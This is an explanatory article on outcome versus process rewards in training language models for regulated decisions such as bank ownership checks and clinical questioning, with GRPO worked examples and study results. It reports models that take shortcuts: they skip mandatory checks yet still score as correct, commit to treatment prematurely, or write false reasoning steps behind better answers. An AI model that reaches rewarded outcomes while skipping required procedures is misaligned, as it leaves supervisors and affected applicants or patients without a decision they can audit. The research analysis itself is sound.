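# Training language models to follow required procedures as well as reach correct decisions

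## Why the procedure counts, and how models are trained

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do work such as lending, screening bank customers and approving medical treatment, where a law or professional protocol sets out how to reach a decision as well as what a good decision is. Two measures describe how well a model does this work. Outcome accuracy is how often its final decision matches the reference decision, the one that experts or the known facts of the case support. Process fidelity is how closely its steps match those that a protocol, guideline or policy requires. A model can do well on outcome accuracy and badly on process fidelity, and training that rewards only the final decision does little to correct this.

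Suppose a bank must decide whether to open a first account for a small company, and gives the case to an AI agent, a model that can call software tools such as a company register. US rules require the bank to find out who owns the company and verify the owners' identities. The company is honest, so the right decision is to open the account. The case can go four ways.

| | Ownership check done | Ownership check skipped |
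|---|---|---|
| **Account opened (right)** | Right result, valid procedure | Right result, invalid procedure |
| **Account refused (wrong)** | Wrong result despite the check | Wrong result and no check |

An accuracy score is 1 for both entries in the top row and 0 for both in the bottom row, whether or not the agent checked the owners. The top right entry is the problem, because the score doesn't show that it is a failure. A shortcut is a way of reaching the rewarded answer that omits required steps, and the result is called an ungrounded correct answer. Shortcuts can be very accurate. If 95 of every 100 applicant companies are honest, an agent that opens every account without checking anything scores 95%.

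### Why regulated work prescribes steps

On the day a bank opens an account, nobody knows whether the customer will later launder money through it. A supervisor cannot yet judge whether the decision was correct, but can inspect the steps the bank took. Applicants also have an interest in the procedure, because they cannot contest a refusal without knowing what it was based on.

When a US lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires it to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender cannot just cite internal policy or a failed credit score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore breaks the rule if it gives a plausible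 reason that played no part in the refusal, even if the refusal was sound. The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in April 2026, but its July examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), restates this duty.

The customer due diligence rule against money laundering requires banks to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In a February order, FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, limited this duty to when the company opens its first account, when the bank later learns facts that cast doubt on its information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. A bank that skips the check at the first account breaks the rule even if the company is honest. FinCEN still expected to revise the rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but had issued no proposal by March.

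Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the US public health insurance that mainly serves older people. Its insurers must base each medical-necessity decision on coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes (42 CFR 422.101, eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, July 2026 text). An insurer that ignores the notes breaks this rule even if a full review would also have led to a refusal.

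### Three things called "process"

Researchers use the word "process" for three different things, and evidence about one of them may establish little about the others.

The execution trace is the logged sequence of tool calls, arguments and results. The software around the model keeps this log, so a lookup that never happened does not appear in it. In the bank's case, an auditor could use the trace to establish whether the agent queried the company register, what name it searched for, whether it did this before or after approving the account, and what the register returned. The auditor could not establish from the trace that the result affected the decision, because an agent may fetch the ownership record and then decide as it would have without it.

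Written reasoning is the text a model produces before its answer. A human reader or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) can check whether the text covers the required considerations and whether each step follows from the last. But a model can write that it has verified the owners without calling any tool. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) cautioned that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the neural network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers).

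That internal computation turns the case into a decision, and nobody can read it the way an auditor reads a log. Researchers mostly study it by experiment, altering one fact in the case or one step in the written reasoning and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, the decision depended on that fact or step, at least in that case.

The legal rules require different kinds of evidence. Customer due diligence is a duty to carry out a check, so a good log provides much of the evidence needed. Regulation B requires more, because "factors actually considered" refers to what produced the refusal. When a language model made the decision, neither the log nor a fluent explanation establishes what those factors were. The Medicare rule raises the same difficulty, since a log could show that the system opened the clinical notes but not that it based the decision on them.

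### How training rewards a decision

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs through training that raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. SFT teaches the sequence of checks if the examples show every check, but only verdicts if they contain just a case and its verdict.

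In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the final decision, and is typically 1 if the decision matches the reference and 0 if it does not. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. It can come from an ordinary program that searches the log for a required call, or from a process reward model, which is a second model trained to judge steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that a learned judge, unlike a program, only predicts whether a step is good, and the model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. A program is harder to exploit, but it checks only what its author specified.

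Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each with the others. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. The method, as described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), also limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

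Suppose the agent attempts the bank's case four times and produces one rollout of each kind. With an outcome reward, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every score is 0.5 away from the mean. Both correct rollouts get (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and both wrong ones get −1. The last two columns show the results if the developer adds a process reward of 0.5 whenever the log contains the ownership check.

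| Rollout | Check | Account | Outcome reward | Advantage | Outcome + process reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Done | Opened | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| 2 | Skipped | Opened | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.45 |
| 3 | Done | Refused | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | Skipped | Refused | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |

(The figures use the population formula for the standard deviation. Software that divides by n − 1 gives ±0.87 in place of ±1, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

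Under the outcome reward alone, rollout 2 gets as much reinforcement as rollout 1. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same value, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so approving without a check in rollout 2 earns the same +1 as the register lookup in rollout 1. The lookup in rollout 3 gets −1 because the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. Checking appears once in a rewarded rollout and once in a penalised one, so the group as a whole doesn't push the model towards the check or away from it. An outcome reward encourages or discourages a required step only where the step changes the result.

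Some details of the method make the problem a little worse. If all four rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so a model that already decides well learns nothing from these scores about whether to check. If only one rollout in four is correct, its advantage is +1.73, so training strongly reinforces it even if it was a lucky guess. The textbook describes a 2025 proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, though this would give less weight to hard questions that the model rarely gets right. The original objective in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the length of each rollout, which gives each token of a short correct rollout more weight than each token of a long one. Skipping a check shortens the rollout, so this may tilt training slightly towards skipping checks.

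The process reward favours checking, but rollout 2, which took the shortcut, still has a positive advantage. In this group, that advantage would become negative only if the bonus exceeded 1, the reward for a correct decision. But then rollout 3, which checked the owners and wrongly refused an honest company, would have a positive advantage. Unless the reward design changes, the developer has to choose whether to tolerate reinforcing the shortcut or the wrong refusal. One possible change is answer gating, which gives the process reward only when the final answer is correct.

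### What the mathematics experiments measured

Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, made the first systematic comparison of outcome and process training, using a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. For the most outcome-based method, they prompted the model with five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, kept those that reached the correct answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. This is a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO, but it uses the same kind of reward. For the process-based method, they used SFT on complete solutions written by people.

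The paper reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the model gives the wrong number. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step in the solution. The trace here is written reasoning, since the model had no meaningful log of actions. In some versions, a reward model trained either on final answers or on human labels for individual steps picked the solution to submit.

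| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

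The first two rows are nearly level on final answers, but about one in five of the outcome-trained model's correct answers relied on a faulty step, compared with about one in nine for SFT. In one of the faulty solutions, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters examined 200 correctly answered problems per model and often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's trace error is 7.9% if both raters had to flag a mistake and 31.7% if only one did. The corresponding figures for SFT are 4.8% and 18.0%.

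Unexpectedly, the reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct made predictions that matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check steps, perhaps because that is easier than working out the answer. This helps explain why using it to choose solutions cut trace error so much, and why reinforcement learning against its scores, starting from the same five-example prompt, reduced trace error to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to mathematics.

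In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made the comparison on harder problems. They used models built on GPT-4 and a set of competition math problems called MATH. They paid people to label solution steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They then trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, and had each choose the best of many sampled solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment leaves open how a model behaves under process reward.

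The step-trained judge picked a solution with the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, a final-answer error of 21.8%. On recent science and mathematics exams, its final-answer error was 27.1%, against 36.2% for the outcome-trained judge. Because the two judges had learned from different training sets, the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large step-trained judge in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results. The team graded each chosen solution automatically by its final answer, so these results include no measure of trace error, and the 78.2% figure does not show how often the reasoning was sound.

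PRM800K is still used for training, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). But human labels are expensive, so much later work generates labels automatically. In one common method, described in *MM-PRM* (2025), a program samples many continuations from a step and counts the step as reliable if they often reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from Lean, a formal proof checker.

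None of this carries over directly to a domain where the steps themselves are mandatory. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards sound steps to some extent. Uesato and colleagues expected this link to be weaker in other domains, where undesirable behaviour can improve the measured outcome. A skipped check may also have no effect on the outcome. For example, the decision to accept an honest company is still correct if nobody verified its owners.

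The labels also differ. Annotators in the grade-school study looked for the first step that was incorrect or that put the right solution out of reach, so they had no step to mark when a solution left out a line of working but still reached the right answer. The sampling method has a similar gap. If continuations succeed equally often with and without the ownership check, the method neither rewards the check nor penalizes its absence.

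Steps are often easier to label automatically in a mandatory procedure than in a mathematical solution. Lightman and colleagues relied on people to label the steps of mathematical solutions, which can take many valid routes, because they saw no simple way to automate the work. A compliance policy often names its steps in advance, so a program can search an execution trace for them. It is therefore fairly easy to reward a model for performing a check, but harder to reward it for using what the check found.

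## Clinical agents rewarded only for the final action

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to choose what to ask, when to stop asking and how to treat. Asking more questions makes the decision better informed but takes time. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied what a language model learns about this trade-off when its reward is based on the final action, with a small penalty for each question. Their simulated patients were simple enough for a program to calculate the best possible sequence of questions. Training on this reward raised the average score in all three tasks, but the agents ended up asking far fewer questions, and in two of the tasks they did worse on high-risk patients.

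### How the simulated cases work

Each patient has a hidden state, μ, which determines how good each action is, and a fixed list of findings, each present or absent. The agent sees the complaint or request but none of the findings that matter. At each turn it either asks about one finding, which the simulator reports accurately, or commits to an action, which ends the case.

| Task | Hidden state | Findings the agent can ask about | Final actions |
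|---|---|---|---|
| Medication refill (blood-pressure drugs or anti-inflammatory painkillers) | Severity: none, moderate or high | 12 | 5, including approving, changing the dose and escalating |
| Acute diagnosis (chest or abdominal complaints) | Severity: none, moderate or high | 18 | 5, from routine evaluation to emergency treatment |
| Dose adjustment (anticoagulants) | Clot risk combined with bleeding risk, 9 states | 6 | 3: no treatment, reduced dose, full dose |

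When the agent commits, it receives the reward

R = U(μ, a) − 0.03 × n

where a is the chosen action, n is the number of questions, and U is a table of scores that Murphy and Saenz wrote by hand. An action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 after three questions. In one emergency with chest pain, the best sequence is to ask about troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), signs of poor blood supply on the heart tracing, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure. This patient has all four, and emergency treatment then earns 0.83.

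Because Murphy and Saenz built the simulator, they know how common each hidden state is and how often each finding occurs in it. A program can therefore go through every question and possible answer, work out the best action after each, and find the policy (the rule for choosing the next step) with the highest expected reward. They call this policy the exact adaptive oracle. It stops asking questions when no remaining question is likely to improve the decision by more than the penalty for asking it. In the diagnosis task, it asks 3.9 questions per patient on average.

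The oracle skips any question worth less than 0.03 in expected reward, so it isn't following a protocol. A bank, by contrast, must check ownership even when the answer is predictable. An agent that asks less than the oracle breaks no rule in the simulator, and is at fault only because it gives up expected reward.

Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google with about 4 billion parameters. They used GRPO on 300 simulated cases per task, comparing eight rollouts for each patient. They tested the model on 60 new cases per task, with 12 rollouts each, and scored the tests with R even when training had used a different reward.

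### When asking less pays

A hypothetical example with round numbers shows how a penalty for asking questions can favour a careless agent. Suppose each question reduces the reward by 0.05, a correct action earns 1, an incorrect action earns 0, and 5% of patients are emergencies. One agent always asks four questions and always acts correctly, so its reward is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Another asks one question and treats every patient as a routine case. It acts correctly for 95% of patients, so its average reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

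If a missed emergency scores −L instead of 0, the careless agent's average becomes 0.90 − 0.05L, and the careful agent scores higher only if L is greater than 2. If the real harm of a missed emergency is ten times the value of a correct action, a reward that sets L at 0 understates that harm. The developer can correct this by changing the score for a missed emergency, without rewarding any individual step.

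The right price may still fail to teach the careful policy, because of how GRPO uses it. Suppose that, for every patient, half of the rollouts ask one question and half ask four. For a routine patient the short rollouts earn 0.95 and the long ones 0.80. The short rollouts therefore get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. For an emergency the signs are reversed, but the size is still 1 whether L is 0 or 1,000, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Out of 100 patients, 95 push the model towards one question and 5 towards four. (Without the division, the two pressures would balance at L = 2, as they should.)

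In that situation, the outcome reward is set correctly, but the training lacks a signal about which steps were useful. A process reward can supply one. If each useful question earned more than its 0.05 penalty, the longer rollouts would score higher for routine patients too. The agent might then ask too many questions, because it would be rewarded for asking.

Neither remedy fully ensures that an agent follows a mandatory procedure. Suppose the first question reveals every emergency, and an agent asks the other three only when the first answer is alarming. This agent averages 0.94, which beats asking every patient all four questions at any value of L. If a protocol requires all four, no reward or penalty on the outcome will make the agent comply, so the developer has to reward or enforce asking the questions.

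Murphy and Saenz's oracle maximises the same reward R that the outcome-only agents trained on, so it helps to distinguish a wrongly set penalty for asking questions from a missing training signal. With the penalties used in the diagnosis task, the best policy asks almost four questions. An agent that asks fewer than two has therefore not learned the behaviour that maximises its reward.

### Credit for reducing uncertainty

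Outcome-only GRPO uses R alone. The only feature of the procedure that affects R is its length, and length counts against the agent.

In the second method, which Murphy and Saenz call credit-assignment GRPO, a question earns extra reward if its answer reduces uncertainty about the hidden state. The simulator can calculate the probability p of each state given the findings so far, and from these probabilities the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The credit for question t and the training reward are

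Φₜ = H(before the answer) − H(after the answer)

R(train) = R + λ × (sum of all Φₜ)

where λ sets how much the credit counts. If a patient is equally likely to be a routine case or an emergency, the entropy is 0.69. An answer that makes "routine" 90% likely lowers it to 0.33, so the question earns a credit of about 0.37. With λ at 0.2 this adds 0.07 to the reward, more than twice the question's cost. A repeated question adds nothing and still costs 0.03.

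The credits in a dialogue add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, because the entropy after one answer is the entropy before the next. The total therefore depends on how much a perfect reasoner could learn from the collected findings, whether or not the agent used them. The credits enter GRPO as part of one score for the whole dialogue, so an informative question and a wasted one in the same rollout still get the same advantage.

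The formula can also penalise a good question. If the chance of an emergency starts at 10% and a warning sign raises it to 50%, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and the credit is −0.37. The agent recovers the loss only if it keeps asking until it is clear whether there is an emergency. Murphy and Saenz point out another weakness, that a finding can reduce uncertainty without changing what the doctor should do. They suggest that later work could reward questions by how likely they are to change the best action.

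The third method separates gathering information from choosing an action. In the first phase, the model can only ask questions, and it is rewarded for collecting findings from which the hidden state can be inferred. In the second, it can only choose an action, and its reward is that action's score U. Both phases use the same network but update it separately, so the pressure to finish early doesn't compete with the pressure to ask. In the second phase, the model receives only the findings it requested in the first. At test time, the phases run one after the other as a single dialogue.

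### Results in acute diagnosis

Murphy and Saenz ran the comparison between outcome-only training and uncertainty credit three times, with a different random seed each time. The ± figures are standard deviations across those runs, and the other rows come from one run each. The third column is the published average reward with the penalties for asking questions added back, which gives a rough measure of how good the final actions were.

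| Training | Questions | Reward before question costs | Reward | Reward, high-risk patients | Moderate-risk patients with a near-optimal rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% |
| Outcome only | 1.82 ± 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 38% ± 18 |
| Uncertainty credit (λ = 0.2) | 2.08 ± 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 67% ± 10 |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 4.4 | 0.46 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% |
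| Separate phases, step 60 (final) | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% |

The outcome-only agents gained 0.034 over the untrained model, and about 0.02 of that came from asking fewer questions. Their typical failure was premature commitment, or acting before obtaining the findings that the decision needs. On one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, an outcome-only agent asked a single question and admitted the patient to hospital in 6 of 12 rollouts. This earned 0.17, whereas the oracle asked four questions, chose emergency treatment and earned 0.83. Admission is a hedge because, as an intermediate action, it scores tolerably for common patients, though badly for rare emergencies.

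With uncertainty credit, the agents asked only slightly more questions than without it. They asked about half as many as the oracle and averaged 1.1 to 1.5 on high-risk patients. They still scored higher on the unmodified reward, so they had not merely learned to collect the bonus. The clearest gain was among the 35 moderate-risk patients, for whom an extra finding often changes the best action. The gain in overall reward is less certain because the ranges across seeds overlap.

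The measure in the last column is lenient because a patient counts if at least one of the 12 rollouts earns within 0.03 of the oracle's reward. A behaviour that appears in only one rollout in ten would still score about 72%. The measure also depends only on reward, so a lucky guess after one question can count as near-optimal.

The high-risk results rest on two patients. The untrained model and all three agents trained with uncertainty credit produced a near-optimal rollout for the same one of these patients, but one of the three outcome-only agents did not. That miss lowered the outcome-only agents' average share of high-risk patients with a near-optimal rollout from 50% to 33%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. One miss is too little to establish that outcome-only training makes emergencies more dangerous. The drop in questions is much firmer evidence, since it hardly varied between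 seeds.

Separating the phases produced the best results for high-risk patients at step 40, but Murphy and Saenz chose that checkpoint by looking at the test cases. By step 60 the advantage was gone, though the agent still asked extra questions. Among low-risk patients, the share with a near-optimal rollout fell from 48% to 4% because the agent kept investigating people it should have sent on. Its final actions were still much better than those of the outcome-only agents, scoring 0.46 against 0.34 before the penalty for questions, which removed most of the difference. A clinic that considered the 0.03 penalty too high might reasonably prefer this agent.

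### Too little credit and too much

Murphy and Saenz varied λ in the dose-adjustment task to find out how much credit to give a question. The oracle asks roughly 2.8 questions per patient in this task.

| Training | Questions | Dialogues with one question | Reward before question costs | Reward | Reward, high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 74% | 0.06 | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| Outcome only | 1.40 | 91% | 0.03 | −0.012 | 0.627 |
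| Credit, λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.03 | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| Credit, λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | 0.04 | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| Credit, λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | 0.03 | −0.091 | 0.446 |

A useful question in this task lowers entropy by about 0.33. With λ at 0.03, the credit for such a question is 0.01, a third of the penalty for asking it, and the agent asks as few questions as it does with no credit. With λ at 0.1, the credit is 0.033 and roughly cancels the penalty. With λ at 0.2, the credit is 0.066, so each such question is a net gain for the agent even if the answer doesn't affect the dose. The agent then asks more questions than the oracle and earns the lowest reward of all.

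Murphy and Saenz consider λ = 0.1 the best calibrated setting because its average number of questions, about 2.8, is close to the oracle's. But 62% of the dialogues at that setting ended after one question, so the other 38% must have averaged more than five, in a task with only six findings to ask about. An average close to the oracle's can therefore come from a mixture of hasty and exhaustive dialogues.

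The high-risk column is misleading in a different way, because its higher reward doesn't show that the agent became safer. Outcome-only training raised the reward for patients at high risk of a clot from 0.396 to 0.627, but when Murphy and Saenz inspected the dialogues, they found that the agent was choosing aggressive treatment on little information. That treatment suits patients who are likely to have a clot, but the agent hadn't established that these patients were, so its correct answers were ungrounded.

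None of the trained agents chose better actions on average than the untrained model, as measured by reward before question penalties. Outcome-only training made the actions slightly worse but still raised the total reward, because the reduction in question penalties outweighed the loss from worse actions. Asking questions could add little in this task, since its oracle earns only 0.075 more than the best fixed action, compared with 0.161 in the diagnosis task. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little.

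### Reinforcement learning after a careful start

Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Murphy and Saenz used the refill task to test whether an agent that learns a careful procedure in the first stage keeps it through the second. They fine-tuned the model on example dialogues that followed a medication-safety procedure, then continued training with GRPO.

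| Training | Questions | Reward | Reward, high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| SFT only | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| SFT, then outcome only | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.032 |
| SFT, then uncertainty credit | 1.6 | 0.415 | 0.043 |

SFT improved the results for high-risk patients but lowered the average reward, largely because the agent over-investigated harmless requests. Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward then more than halved the number of questions the agent asked. Compared with the untrained model, the average reward was now higher, but the high-risk reward was far lower. Uncertainty credit delayed this decline but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk reward was 0.205 with the credit and −0.007 without it, but by the end of training the two agents were almost equally hasty.

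Murphy and Saenz attribute the higher average to trimmed questions, but asking 1.5 fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 of the outcome-only agent's 0.113 gain. The rest must have come from better-scoring decisions on patients who were not at high risk. On the published averages, the 53 such patients in the test set gained about 0.15 each, and the 7 high-risk patients lost about 0.16 each. A high-risk patient would have to count roughly seven times as much as any other before the SFT agent scored higher overall. A developer who thinks the SFT agent is safer therefore has a problem with how the scoring weights patients, as well as with training.

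In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz tested whether reinforcement learning can make up for cases missing from the supervised examples. They removed all or most of the emergencies from a diagnosis agent's training data and tested the agent on 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk. With every emergency removed, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no such choices to reinforce. With 30% of the emergencies kept, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of its rollouts and produced at least one near-optimal rollout for each of the 14 high-risk patients, but its average reward on those patients was −0.285.

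Further training with uncertainty credit raised that average to 0.092, but it also cut the share of high-risk patients with a near-optimal rollout from 100% to 14% and lowered the overall reward from 0.337 to 0.236. Training in separate phases raised the high-risk average to 0.040, but the agent again asked too many questions, at 4.3 per patient. Neither method made the agent reliable in emergencies.

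The starting agent in this experiment scored 0.337 while asking 3.0 questions. Outcome-only training reached 0.285 with 1.8 questions, although on a different sample of patients. So the outcome-only agents probably stopped early even though a model of this size can benefit from more answers.

### Other ways to price and credit questions

Murphy and Saenz kept the question penalty at 0.03 throughout, so their experiments cannot establish how much it contributed to the shorter dialogues. *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to question simulated patients and choose a diagnosis from a list, with no penalty for questions. Outcome-only GRPO raised the number of questions per case from 1.46 to 2.25 and accuracy from 49.5% to 58.7%. This suggests that outcome rewards don't shorten dialogues by themselves, at least where an extra question carries no penalty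 and often helps.

Agents can also perform worse when there is no penalty for asking questions. In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that corrects health misinformation and may first ask what the user believes and why. With no penalty for questions, its dialogues averaged 5.83 turns and a judge model rated the quality of its corrections at 0.51 out of 1. With a penalty of 0.01, which grew with each question already asked, dialogues averaged 3.56 turns and quality rose to 0.72. Penalties of 0.03 and 0.05 gave 3 turns and a quality of 0.71. The users were simulated, but the result suggests that removing the penalty would be a poor way to stop agents from committing to a decision too early.

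Li and colleagues also tried a more precise form of process credit. At a given point in the dialogue, their method samples four possible questions, and a simulated patient with access to the full record answers all of them, including the three that the agent will not go on to use. A second model then estimates the probability u of the correct diagnosis after each answer. The credit for a question is

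credit = (u − mean u of the four) ÷ standard deviation of the four

and it applies only to the words of that question. A question earns credit by being more useful than the alternatives at the same moment, so the agent gains nothing by asking more. Accuracy rose to 63.1% with 1.51 questions per case, a third fewer than under outcome-only GRPO. The improvement was uneven, and on one of the four test sets it was only 0.2 points.

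This avoids the excessive questioning that a large λ produced. But like the automatic labels for mathematics, it gives no credit for a required step that rarely changes the result, such as asking every patient about allergies. It would teach the agent to ask something else instead.

Training a model to follow prescribed steps requires a reward that refers to those steps. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes such a reward for judging whether a gene causes a disease, a task in which expert criteria divide the evidence into set categories. A supervising model decides which specialist agents to consult, each responsible for one category. Training on the outcome alone gave an accuracy of 0.732 and a process score of 0.392. The process score is an F1, which is high only if the model takes most of the right steps and few wrong ones.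 Adding a process reward raised accuracy slightly, to 0.750, and the process score to 0.520, which is still far from full compliance.

### Premature commitment in larger models

Murphy and Saenz tested one small model on patients whose findings are always clear and whose answers are always true. No clinician validated the table of scores, and every result except the main diagnosis comparison comes from a single run. Evidence from larger models and more realistic cases suggests that premature commitment also occurs outside this setting, but none of it isolates the effect of an outcome reward.

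In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions. Five leading models still picked one of the remaining answers 55% to 81% of the time. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds and let them request one item of clinical data at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%. The models obtained about 57% of the available data in the first two rounds but 26% in the last, where they often left the genetic results that determine treatment unread. Models that requested more of the data were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though stronger models may simply be better at both.

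Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested the effect of timing. They revealed the findings in each of 1,050 published cases one at a time, and after each finding the model could wait or give a final diagnosis. Three other AI models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence ruled out every alternative, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Qwen3-8B, the model family and size that Li and colleagues trained, answered before that point in 99.1% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24.6%. Switching on extended reasoning made early answers more common, and all seven models tested that way answered early in 94% to 99.7% of cases. When Feng and colleagues took the cases a model had answered too early and held back its answer until the marked point, its accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending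 on the model.

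## Medical models with better answers and worse reasoning

The clinical agents in Murphy and Saenz's simulator skipped questions, which anyone could count from the log. Written reasoning can also seem complete when many of its steps are false. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found this in a medical model trained by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger "teacher". The student's answers improved, but the share of its reasoning steps that a judge model marked as false rose from 31% to 50%.

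### How the audit worked

The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions to training questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Jiang and colleagues kept the solutions that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned the student model, Qwen3-8B, on them. This is SFT rather than reinforcement learning, but they still selected the reasoning by its final answer.

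They then tested the student before and after training on 1,273 new questions. A program split one solution per question into steps, and the judge model Kimi-K2.6 labelled each step correct, false or uncertain. The judge received the question, the correct answer and a single step, and was instructed to ignore how confident the step sounded. Step error is the share of false steps among those labelled correct or false.

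| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Calibration error (mismatch between confidence and accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Step error | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Step error where both students answered correctly (784 questions) | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Step error, judge not shown the correct answer (500 questions) | 28.8% | 46.2% | – |
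| Step error, clinical expert (estimated from 150 steps) | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

Before training, the student wrote about 5.6 correct reasoning steps and 2.4 false ones per question. After training on reasoning from a teacher that made fewer errors, it wrote 3.2 of each.

Majority voting helps explain how the answers could improve while the reasoning got worse. Training changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already come second in the original student's vote, so a modest shift in votes was enough to make it win. The vote doesn't depend on whether each sentence of the reasoning is true.

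Jiang and colleagues also sorted the steps by function with a keyword-matching program. The categories included proposing or weighing diagnoses, ruling out options, correcting an earlier step and stating a medical fact. Errors rose in every category, and most in proposing or weighing diagnoses, where step error rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. But a judge given the answer may mark down a reasonable suspicion that turned out to be wrong. When the answer was hidden, step error in that category rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

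The size of the overall decline depends heavily on the judge. The error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3% under GLM-4-32B and from 18.2% to 26.0% under Hunyuan-A13B. Both judges left more than half the steps unlabeled, and if all of those steps were correct, the gaps would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. The clinical expert, who didn't know which model had written each step, ranked the models in the same order as Kimi. That makes the direction credible, though it rests on one person and a small sample.

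### What caused the decline

The audit compares one model before and after one training recipe, on the same questions and with the same judge, so it supports the limited causal claim that fine-tuning on these solutions made the student's reasoning less accurate. It doesn't establish that selecting solutions by their final answers caused the decline. To test that, Jiang and colleagues would have needed to train a second student on solutions whose steps someone had checked. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the full cause.

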